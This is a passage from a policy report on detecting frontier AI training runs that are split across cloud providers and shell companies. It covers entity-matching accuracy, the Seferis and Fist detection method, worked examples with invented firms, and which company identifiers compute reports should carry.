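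The test also used a slightly different standard for a match from the one a pool would need. The bank rejects a name that is misspelled or out of date, even when it clearly refers to the right company. A compute analyst would want to accept such names.

#### Sanctions lists and company registers

A much larger test comes from OpenSanctions, which combines sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources. Its analysts decide whether pairs of records from different sources describe the same person or organization. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) published 755,540 of these pairs and tested several matching methods on samples of them.

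The organization's existing matcher had an F1 score of 91.3%. GPT-4o scored 99.0%, and a smaller DeepSeek model that an office could run on its own computers scored 98.2%. The DeepSeek model would suit a pool that didn't want to send confidential customer records to an AI company. Two later models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did slightly worse than GPT-4o.

These scores overstate how well every method works. About a third of the pairs are secondary records, such as links between politicians and the offices they hold, which OpenSanctions merges automatically and which always count as matches. A program that labeled every pair a match would score 87%. Only 23% of the pairs concern companies and other organizations, and Smith and colleagues give no separate score for them.

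Error rates among the non-matching pairs are more informative. The existing matcher accepted about 62% of these pairs and GPT-4o about 4%, as calculated from the published results. OpenSanctions had deliberately set its matcher to accept too many pairs so that analysts could review them. In one case, the matcher scored two men on a Pakistani list at 0.98 because they had the same name, although they had different national ID numbers and fathers. GPT-4o's 4% is a large improvement, but it is similar to the 4.6% in Gupta's test and would still create many false links in a large pool.

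The dataset also provides little evidence about Chinese companies, because only 0.4% of its names are in Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. Smith and colleagues found that language models had particular trouble when the same name appeared in different alphabets. They didn't test whether the models could recognize a company that was trying to avoid detection.

They told the models to answer "match" unless they found a conflict, and not to treat missing information as a difference. This makes sense for OpenSanctions, whose typical record has only five fields filled in and whose candidate pairs already resemble each other. It could be risky in a compute pool, because a shell company that supplied only a common name would conflict with few other records, and the models might match it to several unrelated companies.

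### Same company or same owner?

Even a perfect score in these tests wouldn't show that a program could find a developer's subsidiaries, because a subsidiary and its parent may share no details.

Gupta tested this second task on 54,864 pairs of American government contractors and possible parent companies, taking the correct answers from the contractors' own registrations. The results depend almost entirely on whether the two names are similar.

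| Names of subsidiary and parent | Links found by the best spelling-based method | Links found by a small language model |
|---|---|---|
| Identical after cleaning | 100% | 100% |
| Share a distinctive word | 49.9% | 64.3% |
| Share no distinctive word | 4.2% | 4.7% |

The last row covers nearly a quarter of the real links, such as the one between Blue Aerospace and its owner, HEICO. Nothing in either name suggests this link, so a better measure of name similarity wouldn't help.

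Gupta combined seven blocking methods, including ones based on sound, location and meaning, but they still missed 93.2% of the links between companies whose names had no distinctive word in common, so those pairs were never scored. Addresses and telephone numbers added little, because 94% of the parents had no contracts of their own and so no contact details in the data. When a subsidiary and its parent both had an address, the addresses matched in at most 10% of cases.

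Gupta didn't test the largest language models. A large model might have learned from public documents that HEICO owns Blue Aerospace, or that ByteDance owns Spring. But to find out who owns a private shell company set up last month, it would need to search a source that names the owner.

Similar details in two customer records can't prove that the companies are under common control. Companies that share an address and a telephone number may have the same owner or only the same formation agent, and their records would look identical in both cases. An analyst would need outside evidence, such as ownership data or a list of subsidiaries, to tell which is true.

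Publicly traded American companies file lists of their important subsidiaries with the SEC. Gupta used these lists to check the hard links, those between companies whose names share no distinctive word, and confirmed 64% of the ones he checked. When he compared the same subsidiaries with lists from randomly chosen parents, only 0.16% appeared to match. The lists can omit minor subsidiaries, and private developers that don't report to the SEC don't file them.

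## How would matching errors affect the detection of split training runs?

A regulator mainly needs to know whether a developer's total is above the threshold, and some links matter much more than others for that. A missed link can hide an entire training run or leave the result unchanged. Precision and recall don't capture this difference because they weight all errors of the same kind equally.

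### Adding up one customer's jobs

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to find split training runs in the records that compute providers keep. A developer might split a run into successive jobs, each continuing from the partly trained model that the last one produced, or into simultaneous jobs that regularly exchange model updates. The method covers both, as well as training that a customer disguises as other work.

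The software first decides which jobs could be training. It counts a job as training if the customer declares it as such. Otherwise it compares three measurements with fixed limits: the total number of operations, the operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, and a job that reaches one or two counts as potentially training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations, so that even a job with 1% of the reportable amount is still considered. They argue that customers can't evade this test by disguising a training job, because they can add fake activity but can't reduce the computing the job needs.

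The software then takes one customer's ID and collects all the jobs under it that could be training. It adds them up in three ways:

- jobs that ran one after another
- jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data
- combinations of the two.

If any of these sums reaches 10^26 operations, the software marks the customer for inspection. Suppose Tarn Research uses 6 × 10^25 operations at one provider in spring and the same amount at another in summer. Neither job reaches the threshold, but the software adds them and gets 1.2 × 10^26. If both jobs ran in spring, the software would add them only if they had exchanged enough data.

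The software also marks customers who compute too fast. Seferis and Fist would set this speed limit so low that a developer under it would need three or four years to train a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time), and the model would be out of date by then. They give no figure, but under Heim and colleagues' assumptions, 10^26 operations over three years would take about 4,900 H100s. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article from a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, enough for about 3,200 customers of that size. The speed limit could therefore catch many ordinary customers. An official who inspected one of them might find a lawful job below the threshold and still not know whether it was part of a larger run. The examples below use only the limit on total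 operations.

Both limits apply to each customer ID separately. If Tarn Research and Sedge Systems have different IDs, the software never adds their jobs together, even if the two companies exchange data all day. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could protect privacy by reporting customer codes instead of legal names, but they don't explain how to give companies in the same group a shared code, which is necessary for an accurate total.

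### Do the method's assumptions hold?

Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical. Their argument is theoretical, based on five assumptions about providers and customers, and they report no trial with real customer records.

They assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training. In *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) track 209 providers that rent out AI chips. Most of these probably couldn't host a run of 10^26 operations, so the assumption may be right as stated. But a provider that hosts one part of a split run needs only enough chips for that part, so a pool would need reports from more companies than the assumption suggests.

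Ownership of the chips is more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Reports from these five companies could therefore cover most of it. Smaller AI clouds are probably the most important owners of the rest, but Epoch AI has no complete breakdown. The large companies can also be resellers. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some computing from smaller clouds and resells it to its own customers. The smaller cloud might then report Microsoft as the customer.

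The assumption about customer checks is weaker. Seferis and Fist write that providers already have to verify their customers' identities, but the US rule that would have required this was only a draft. Even if providers did verify identities, they would learn which company holds the account, not which corporate group it belongs to.

The largest gap is that providers only partly share reports today. Seferis and Fist acknowledge this and consider the main obstacle political. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI computing, also lists incomplete sharing as a limitation, because each provider's records cover only its own customers.

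The software also has to recognize training when a customer doesn't declare it. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, a program could tell apart jobs from ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Researchers ran most of the jobs in such experiments themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, so results might be worse with real customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several providers, and that nobody has systematically tested these programs against deliberate disguise. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) had already listed that as an unsolved problem.

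The fixed limits that Seferis and Fist propose are cruder than these programs, but that can be an advantage when training resembles everyday use of a finished model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from how well each one scores. Producing the answers resembles everyday use, yet it can take most of the computing. In the INTELLECT-2 project, the machines that produced answers used four times as much computing as those that updated the model, according to Epoch AI. A limit based on size would count both kinds of work.

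### Training at several sites

Large developers already train single models at more than one site, partly because it is difficult to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, although the distances between the data centers aren't public. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites but expects developers to build larger single sites first. Training at several sites is therefore not a sign that a developer is avoiding a rule.

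Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs over ordinary internet connections have used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier models. These runs have been growing by about 20 times a year, compared with 5 times for frontier training. At those rates they would take more than five years to catch up, and Epoch AI doubts that these projects will gather enough chips to do so this decade. However, its forecast is about volunteers and small companies that pool spare machines, so it is weak evidence about a wealthy developer that rents large clusters from several providers.

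The Seferis and Fist method uses data traffic to link jobs that run at the same time, but newer training techniques need much less traffic. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing lines between data centers can generally handle. In a simulation with eight data centers, the technique needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

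A steady 0.84 gigabits per second would still add up to about 800 terabytes over 90 days. Seferis and Fist expect this traffic to be noticeable, since they think a frontier model's traffic would be detectable even after a thousandfold reduction. Their method would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a frontier model while exchanging almost no data, which nobody had demonstrated at that scale when they wrote. Kryś and colleagues, however, expect detection to be difficult unless providers share information, and they think work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly.

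### How a missed link can hide a run

Suppose Tarn AI trains one model through eight companies, and the pool receives a report of 2 × 10^25 operations on each. The true total is 1.6 × 10^26. If the pool flags totals of at least 10^26, analysts have to link five of the eight reports to Tarn AI.

Suppose also that analysts link each report with the same probability *p*, and that success with one report doesn't affect the others. The chance of linking at least five is

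P = Σ C(8, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(8 − *k*), for *k* = 5 to 8

where C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* reports out of eight. The last column of the table shows a smaller run of exactly 10^26 operations in five reports, where analysts need every link.

| Chance of linking each report | Eight reports, five links needed | Five reports, five links needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.5% | 59% |
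| 0.7 | 81% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 3% |

Analysts can miss part of a run that is well above the threshold and still detect it, but any omission would hide a run that only just reaches the threshold. For example, they could miss up to 90% of a next-generation run of 10^27 operations and still flag the remaining 10^26. This is another reason to set the threshold slightly above current models, as Heim and colleagues suggest.

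#### When several links depend on one record

The calculation is too optimistic if several links depend on the same ownership record. Suppose four of the eight companies belong to Tarn Holdings and four to Marsh Holdings, and Tarn AI owns both holding companies. Analysts correctly link every company to its holding company, but the record for Marsh Holdings doesn't name a parent. The pool then contains two groups with 8 × 10^25 operations each, and neither reaches the threshold.

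If the missing link instead concerns a single company, the other seven reports still add up to 1.4 × 10^26.

| Missing link | Groups of reports | Largest total | True pairs in the same group | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 28 of 28 | Yes |
| One company to its holding company | 7 and 1 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 21 of 28 | Yes |
| Marsh Holdings to Tarn AI | 4 and 4 | 8 × 10^25 | 12 of 28 | No |

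All the links in the last row are correct, so someone who measured only precision would give the analysts a perfect score.

If detection depends entirely on the link between Marsh Holdings and Tarn AI, and analysts find that link with probability 0.9, they detect the run 90% of the time instead of 99.5%. With a probability of 0.7, the detection rate falls from 81% to 70%. With 0.5, it rises from 36% to 50%, because one successful search connects four reports at once. Relying on shared records therefore reduces detection mainly when the data are otherwise good.

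Analysts with limited time should first check the doubtful links that could change the result. For example, a possible link between two groups of 8 × 10^25 is worth a phone call even if the evidence is weak. A much more likely link between a group of 1.4 × 10^26 and one further report can wait, because officials will be investigating that group anyway.

### How a false merge can create a run

Suppose the reseller Osier Cloud has thirty unrelated customers, each of which trains a small model with 5 × 10^24 operations. Their reports all give Osier's address and billing contact, and a matching program treats them as one customer:

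30 × 5 × 10^24 = 1.5 × 10^26

The pool now shows a large training run that never happened. Each customer used only 5% of the threshold, but analysts would have to remove eleven customers from the pool before its total fell below the threshold.

The full method of Seferis and Fist should avoid most of this error. If the thirty jobs ran at the same time, the software would add together only those that exchanged data, and unrelated customers would have no reason to exchange data. But the training-run report in the 2024 US draft had no field for data traffic, so a pool with the same fields couldn't support this test. The method also adds together jobs that ran one after another, whether or not they exchanged data, so it offers less protection against falsely merging customers who used the same chips in turn.

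A false merge can also hide a real run. If one of the thirty customers were a Tarn AI subsidiary, officials might find that most of the group were small, unrelated firms and close the whole case. They would do better to break up the group and check each customer's other links.

### The reporting floor

The reporting floor is the smallest amount of computing that a provider has to report. The table shows which of the reports above would exist at each floor and how many H100s a customer would need to reach it in 90 days.

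| Reporting floor, in operations | H100s for 90 days | Reports on Tarn AI's run | Reports on Osier's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^25 | 6,000 | 8 | 0 |
| 10^24 | 600 | 8 | 30 |

With a floor of 10^25, the pool would contain all of Tarn AI's reports and none of the thirty that could cause the false merge. That result depends on the invented numbers. In practice, no floor would separate the two cases so neatly.

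The floor also determines how much work matching takes. Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI chips implies that at most about 2,600 customers could reach 10^25 operations in the same 90 days, and 26,000 could reach 10^24. The real numbers would be much lower, since a few companies use a large share of the chips and not all chips are used for training. Still, ten times as many records would give a matching program about a hundred times as many pairs to compare. A government might therefore require reports above 10^25 and have providers keep records of smaller jobs, which officials could request when a group's total was close to the threshold.

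### When a company changes owners

Ownership data can be wrong because they are out of date. Suppose Tarn AI buys Marsh Holdings just before a 90-day run begins. An ownership register with a 28-day reporting deadline might show the change during the first month of training. An LEI record might not show it until the next annual renewal, which could be months after the run ends.

If analysts recalculated old totals whenever ownership data changed, they would eventually find the run. That would help them investigate Tarn AI but not stop the training. Seferis and Fist want to check jobs that are running or scheduled, so late ownership data would be a particular problem for their method.

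A sale can cause the opposite error. Suppose Tarn AI has used 7 × 10^25 operations elsewhere, and its subsidiary Alder has a 90-day contract for 6 × 10^25, which it uses at a steady rate. Tarn AI sells Alder on day 30, and the new owner uses the rest for its own model. Only 2 × 10^25 of Alder's operations belong in Tarn AI's total, which comes to 9 × 10^25. An analyst with the old ownership record would add all 6 × 10^25 and get 1.3 × 10^26. To avoid this, the analyst would need the date of the sale and a record of how many operations Alder had used by then.

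### Which error is worse?

Heim and colleagues worry that even a 5% error rate could be too high, given what might happen to a customer wrongly reported to a regulator. Seferis and Fist, by contrast, would rather inspect some customers unnecessarily than miss a dangerous run. They expect the burden to be acceptable because few companies can afford frontier training. That argument is stronger for fifty customers than for the thousands that a floor of 10^24 might bring in.

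The right balance depends on what an inspection involves. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged group is a real split run, *M* the harm from missing a real run, and *W* the harm from inspecting an innocent group. If an inspection always finds a real run and the cost of inspecting one is negligible, it is worthwhile when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If the inspection is a phone call and missing a run would be 99 times as harmful as an unnecessary call, officials should call whenever the probability is above 1%. If they would instead suspend the customer's computing, *W* would be much higher. If a missed run were only four times as harmful as a wrongful suspension, they should suspend only when the probability is above 20%. These ratios are invented, and nobody can calculate *M* with any confidence, but the same link can clearly justify a phone call without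 justifying a suspension.

At the first stage, a missed link is usually the worse error because it may give officials no reason to investigate, whereas they can correct a false merge by asking the companies about it. This holds only if officials have time to follow up the alerts, because people who see hundreds of false alarms tend to stop taking them seriously. A false merge becomes more harmful once officials can suspend accounts or share a company's records with other governments. In the Osier example, it could interrupt thirty businesses at once and reveal their computing purchases to foreign officials.

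### Evidence that can support or refute a link

Providers have other records that could help officials decide whether two customers are working on the same model. The findings below are invented and concern the two cases above.

| Evidence | The Tarn Holdings and Marsh Holdings companies | Osier's thirty customers |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | All eight jobs start on the same day and pause together | Jobs start, pause and end separately |
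| Data traffic | Large exchanges between the groups at regular intervals | No traffic between customers |
| Payment | One bank account pays for all eight contracts | Each customer pays Osier from its own account |
| Chips | Similar numbers of chips, busy at the same hours | Different numbers and hours |

Together, these findings would be strong evidence that the first group is training one model and the second is not. However, each type of evidence has innocent explanations, and some types are easier to fake than others.

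A shared starting date is weak evidence of a link, since many contracts begin on the first day of a month. Shared pauses are stronger evidence because, in conventional training, a failure at one site can hold up the others. But separate pauses don't rule out a link, because with the technique Douillard describes, the remaining sites keep training when one fails. For a run split into stages, the order of the jobs matters most. A job can't have started from the results of one that began later. If it began just after the other job, officials could look for a transfer about the size of a model. A model with 671 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek v3, takes up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

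When jobs run at the same time, data traffic is probably the best evidence that they belong to one training run. Heim and colleagues note that providers measure the data entering and leaving their clusters and sometimes bill for it. According to Epoch AI, the machines in INTELLECT-1, an earlier project that trained a model over the internet, worked for about 38 minutes and then exchanged updates for about seven. Few other activities would produce that pattern between two companies' clusters for weeks, although scheduled backups might look similar. The absence of the pattern would be weaker evidence that the jobs are unrelated, because Kryś and colleagues think customers could probably disguise their communication patterns.

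Network traffic can also make up for missing ownership data. Seferis and Fist consider a job suspicious if it looks like training and exchanges data with the outside world. If providers applied that rule to all large jobs and compared the network addresses at both ends, they could discover the connection between the Tarn and Marsh groups without knowing who owned either. Analysts could then put both groups under one customer ID and rerun the calculation. Providers would have to cooperate, since each has records of only its own end of the connection.

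Payment records are useful because customers find it very hard to alter what a provider has billed them for. However, the records show who paid, not whose model the chips trained. One account might pay for eight contracts because it belongs to a parent company, a reseller or a lender. Nor do separate accounts show that customers are unrelated, since most large corporate groups have many accounts.

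Chip records are better for checking the reported amounts than for establishing a link. By Heim and colleagues' figures, 5 × 10^24 operations in 90 days would take about 3,000 H100s, so a report with that total for that period and only 300 chips must contain a mistake. Serial numbers could show that two reports describe the same machines at the same hours, so the pool has counted the computing twice. A difference in chip models doesn't rule out a link, because Google has combined two generations of its chips in one training run. If a provider can't measure how hard the chips worked, their power consumption roughly indicates it.

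None of these records identifies the model that a job trained, and providers normally can't look at a customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues describe security features in chips such as the H100 that might let a customer prove selected facts about a job while keeping everything else secret. With such a proof, one of Osier's customers might show that it had trained its own model. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this approach in commercial use. Until it works reliably, the customer would have to persuade officials with contracts, training logs or the model itself.

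## Which identifiers should a compute report carry?

Officials can ask a customer for its contracts or training logs only if they know which company to ask. A compute report therefore needs a code that identifies one legal entity, and additional fields for the parties behind it. Seven kinds of number could serve as that code.

### Seven candidates

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) and the national company number are already familiar. A company number needs a code for the register that issued it, because two registers can issue the same number. GLEIF's list of registers provides these codes.

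The European Unique Identifier (EUID) combines a country code, a register code and the national company number. It lets the EU's linked company registers exchange files, but companies registered only in Singapore, Malaysia or the United States don't have one.

The D-U-N-S number is a nine-digit code from Dun & Bradstreet, an American business data company. It covers far more businesses than the LEI, and Dun & Bradstreet sells information on which businesses belong to the same group. The US government used it to identify its contractors for decades, then replaced it in 2022 with its own identifier.

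The last three candidates are the customer's tax number, its account number at the compute provider, and a new number that regulators would issue to compute customers.

| Identifier | Who has one | Is it unique? | Does it survive a new name? | Who checks the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEI | About 3.4 million entities worldwide, but few subsidiaries | Yes, worldwide | Yes | The issuer, yearly if the company renews |
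| Company number with register code | Nearly every registered company | Yes, worldwide | Yes, but usually not a move to another country's register | The register, with varying care |
| EUID | Companies on registers in the EU and a few neighboring countries | Yes, across those registers | Yes | The national register |
| D-U-N-S number | Hundreds of millions of businesses | One per business location, so a company can have several | Yes | Dun & Bradstreet |
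| Tax number | Most companies, in countries where they pay tax | Within one country | Usually | The tax authority |
| Provider account number | Every customer | Only at that provider, and a customer can open several accounts | Until the account closes | The provider |
| New compute customer number | Every customer the rule covered | If issuers checked for duplicates | If the rule said so | The regulator or its agent |

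| Identifier | Parent data | Cost to the customer | Public access | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEI | Accounting parent, if the company names one | About €89, then €59 a year | Free | 40 issuers under one foundation |
| Company number with register code | Rarely | Part of the registration fee | Usually free for basic details | Each country |
| EUID | None in the code itself | None | Free for basic details | The EU and its members |
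| D-U-N-S number | Yes, for sale | Usually none for the number | Limited | One American company |
| Tax number | None that outsiders can see | None | Often confidential | Each country |
| Provider account number | None | None | None | Each provider |
| New compute customer number | Whatever the rule required | Unknown | Could be confidential | The body that issued it |

The LEI prices come from LEI.direct's *Price list Legal Entity Identifier (LEI)* (2025), which also lists five years at €275. The same issuer charges German companies €59 for a new code and Vietnamese companies €50. London Stock Exchange's *Legal Entity Identifier (LEI)* lists a new code at £65 and a one-year renewal at £50. All these prices exclude tax. Keeping codes for 100 subsidiaries for five years, at €275 each, would cost a developer €27,500, roughly 0.1% of what Spring paid Nscale in 2025 alone.

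LEIs depend less on a single company than D-U-N-S numbers do. In August 2023, GLEIF transferred the codes managed by the American firm DTCC to London Stock Exchange. Companies had to register with the new issuer but kept their codes. If Dun & Bradstreet stopped issuing D-U-N-S numbers, or raised the price of its group data, governments that relied on them would have no other supplier.

Requiring both the LEI and the company number with its register code seems best. The company number exists from the day a company is formed and leads to its official file. The LEI works across borders and sometimes helps find the company's parent. If a provider copies one wrongly, the two will point to different companies and software can catch the mistake. The report should also include the account number, since an official with a question will need it to find the provider's records.

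The one real advantage of a new number is that regulators could issue it to a developer instead of a company. Tarn AI could have one number, and officials could attach to it the LEIs of Tarn Research, Sedge Systems and any other company they had linked to the developer. Someone would still have to decide which companies belonged under the number, and that would be no easier than before, but the decisions would be easier to share.

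### Rules that already require some of the fields

No rule seems to require everything a compute pool would need, but several recent ones contain parts of it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) contains the closest thing to an end-customer field. The January rule lets American companies apply to sell Nvidia H200 chips and similar products to China and Macau. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the applicant must list the intended remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A user counts if it is located in one of those countries or if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The applicant must get the names from the buyer or from another party to the transaction who knows them.

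The January rule also covers model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The applicant must verify that a buyer who rents out the chips won't transfer the weights of models trained on them to any user not listed in the application, unless the bureau agrees. This comes unusually close to requiring the applicant to report who receives the model. However, the application lists *intended* users, so the list may soon be out of date, and the rule doesn't require an LEI or any other code for them.

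The November rule on remote access requires monthly reports to name ultimate parents but does not require an LEI. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so commenters can still suggest adding one.

Malaysia is planning its own disclosure requirements. On November 12, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said companies planning data centers would have to disclose each site's operator, location and the number of AI chips they brought into the country, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) also lists electricity use and reports that he wants to know which hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) are behind each site. He did not say whether operators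 would have to disclose chip models or serial numbers.

The minister later narrowed the requirement to chips under US export controls. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that his ministry had no details yet on operators' customers in China but would collect customer information "on an ongoing basis". Another ministry expects to put a data-center bill before Parliament in 2027. Malaysia could still add codes for customers and their parent companies, and adding them now would take less work than matching several years of names later.

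| Information | US license application, January 2026 | US monthly report, November 2026 | Malaysia's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recipient or operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ultimate parent | Only as a test of which remote users to list | Yes | Hyperscalers behind each site |
| Customers who rent the computing | Intended users from eight countries | No, only end users of the hardware | Planned, but details unsettled |
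| LEI or company number | None prescribed | None listed | None announced |
| Amount of computing | Chip ratings and shipments | Chip rating and quantity | Number of chips |

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, including cloud companies. The standard form identifies corporate suppliers by LEI or EUID, has a field for the supplier's ultimate parent, and ranks subcontractors by their place in the supply chain. *The LEI in Numbers* (Kech, 2026) credits the act with recent growth in LEIs in Latvia and Lithuania. A regulator can therefore collect identifiers for a whole chain of cloud contracts, although this register covers suppliers rather than customers.

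### A sample report

Suppose Tarn AI has a subsidiary in Singapore, Tarn Pacific. Tarn Pacific buys computing from the reseller Osier Cloud, now based in Malaysia, which rents it from Harrow Data in Norway. Between February and April 2027, Osier uses 9 × 10^25 operations at Harrow. It sells 6 × 10^25 of them to Tarn Pacific and 2 × 10^25 to Brack Power, and uses the remaining 1 × 10^25 itself.

The form below shows what Harrow could report about Tarn Pacific's share. It combines ideas from the rules and proposals described so far, and no government or standards body has adopted it. Confidence is "high" if an independent record supports the entry, "medium" if a contract, bill or similar document does, and "low" if someone has only declared it.

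| Field | Entry | Source | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting company | Osier Cloud Sdn. Bhd., with LEI, company number, register code and former names | Malaysian company register | Jan 12, 2027 | High |
| Its ultimate parent | None, owned by one person | Osier's declaration | Jan 12, 2027 | Low |
| Its controlling persons | Name and birth date of Osier's owner | Osier's declaration | Jan 12, 2027 | Low |
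| Reseller | Osier Cloud, same codes | Harrow's contract, which permits resale | Jan 12, 2027 | Medium |
| End customer | Tarn Pacific Pte. Ltd., with the same kinds of codes | Osier's sales contract | Jan 20, 2027 | Medium |
| Its ultimate parent | Tarn AI, with LEI | Tarn AI's audited accounts | Jan 20, 2027 | High |
| Its controlling persons | Lena Tarn | Tarn Pacific's declaration | Jan 20, 2027 | Low |
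| Developer | Tarn AI directs the run and receives the model | Tarn Pacific's declaration | Jan 20, 2027 | Low |
| Compute allocation | No. HD-17-1: 6 × 10^25 of the 9 × 10^25 operations in HD-17 | Osier's bill to Tarn Pacific | May 8, 2027 | Medium |

Osier appears twice because it is both the contracting company and the reseller. If it had bought from another reseller, the form would have a row for each reseller, in order.

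The most important row for a training threshold is the last. Harrow numbers its contract with Osier HD-17, and Osier numbers its sales HD-17-1 and HD-17-2. If Osier also reports those sales in Malaysia, a simple sum of the two countries' reports would be

9 × 10^25 + 6 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.7 × 10^26

With the allocation numbers, software can identify Osier's sales as part of HD-17 and count 9 × 10^25 operations. If Osier failed to report the sale to Tarn Pacific, 7 × 10^25 operations would remain under Osier's name, giving officials a good reason to call Osier. A dishonest reseller could avoid that call by naming a false customer, so officials would still need to compare some reports with payments or usage logs.

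The dates matter because the facts change. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* reported that the minister had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Less than a week later, Malaysia was investigating it, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. A customer's parent company or end use can also change during a contract, so the provider should add a new dated entry and keep the old one.

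Asking chip suppliers and data centers to rate their confidence in each entry could give them a reason to understate it. Jones Day points out that "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a company that recorded "Chinese parent, high confidence" might create evidence against itself. It would be safer to have providers report the source of each entry and let officials rate it.

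### The documented cases on the form

If Aivres is Inspur Systems under a new name, its company number or LEI would connect the two names. If it is a new company, only the parent field could connect it to Inspur.

The parent field would also have revealed that Spring is a subsidiary of ByteDance. The provider, Nscale, could have entered ByteDance's name and cited its own investigation of the two companies as the source.

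The Megaspeed case is harder because a data center that rented computing to Megaspeed could report Megaspeed's codes, parent and owners correctly without mentioning Apex, which was Megaspeed's customer. Apex would appear only in the end-customer field, and the parent field next to it would lead to Alibaba. Since nobody has established who ultimately used the computing, an accurate entry for the developer would be "unknown". A blank would be worse, because a reader couldn't tell whether anyone had asked.

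Codes would also make the result easier to act on. After the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia's investment agency was to tell data-center operators not to host or serve them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). An operator with only the names could confuse Megaspeed's similarly named companies with one another. With registration numbers, it could search for exactly those seven, but it would still miss a newly formed company unless it also checked that company's parent.

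### Do resellers undermine the "few customers" argument?

Heim and colleagues argue that thorough identity checks need to cover only the few customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. If so, the checks are affordable. But resellers could bring thousands of smaller customers into the system, so it's worth checking whether the argument still holds.

A reseller can have only a limited number of large customers, because it can't sell more computing than it has. If reports have to name only end customers that use more than 10^25 operations, Osier, with 9 × 10^25, would have at most nine to name, however many small customers it also served. Total computing across all providers limits the number of large customers in the same way, so adding resellers can change who deals with those customers without raising the maximum.

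The argument is weaker when a developer splits its purchases. Tarn AI could buy 9 × 10^24 operations through each of 12 companies, for a total of 1.08 × 10^26. None of the 12 would reach the floor, so no reseller would have to name them. To find them, regulators would have to lower the floor and accept many more reports.

Colocation data centers, which rent out only space and power to tenants that bring their own chips, cause a similar problem. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing. Malaysia has approved 117 data-center projects, of which 55 were operating in November, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could contact 117 operators in a week, but some operators might have to ask a tenant who the user is, and the tenant might have to ask a reseller.

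The number of frontier-scale customers is probably manageable, but a provider may not know which of its accounts leads to one. The reporting duty should apply to every company in the chain that resells computing or runs its own chips in a rented building, because a form filled in only by the building's owner would often not identify the customer at the end of the chain.

### Choices that regulators would have to make

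#### Should every customer need a code?

A rule for everyone would be simple, and a developer couldn't avoid it by keeping each account small. India's central bank took a similar step in finance in March 2026, when it made LEIs compulsory for all participants in the markets it regulates. Kech reports that the number of Indian LEIs grew 7.1% in the following quarter, compared with 3.0% worldwide.

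Most people who rent AI chips are far below a reporting threshold. Legal entity identifiers (LEIs) for 10,000 small companies would cost €890,000 at €89 each, then €590,000 a year to renew. For 100 large customers, they would cost €8,900, then €5,900 a year. Students and hobbyists also rent chips, and ordinary individuals can't get an LEI.

A reasonable compromise would be to require LEIs from large customers and from every reseller, and company numbers from other companies. Providers have good reason to collect a company number anyway, and providing one costs the customer nothing. If several small accounts later turned out to be connected, officials would at least have exact codes to search for.

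#### Should providers refuse customers whose codes have lapsed?

European investment firms already can't trade for a client that lacks a required LEI. A compute rule could go further and require a current LEI, which would force customers to have their parent information rechecked every year.

The objection to requiring a current LEI is that a lapsed code still identifies the right company. If a provider stopped a 90-day training run because a renewal notice had gone to a former employee, the harm would be far out of proportion to the mistake. A strict rule would also affect Chinese companies much more than others, since nearly all Chinese LEIs have lapsed.

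Regulators could avoid most of the harm by requiring a current code to open an account or sign a new contract, but not to finish a run. For long runs, they could give customers a month to renew. An official should call any customer that hasn't renewed by then, since it would be either very careless or unwilling to update its record.

#### Who should check the information?

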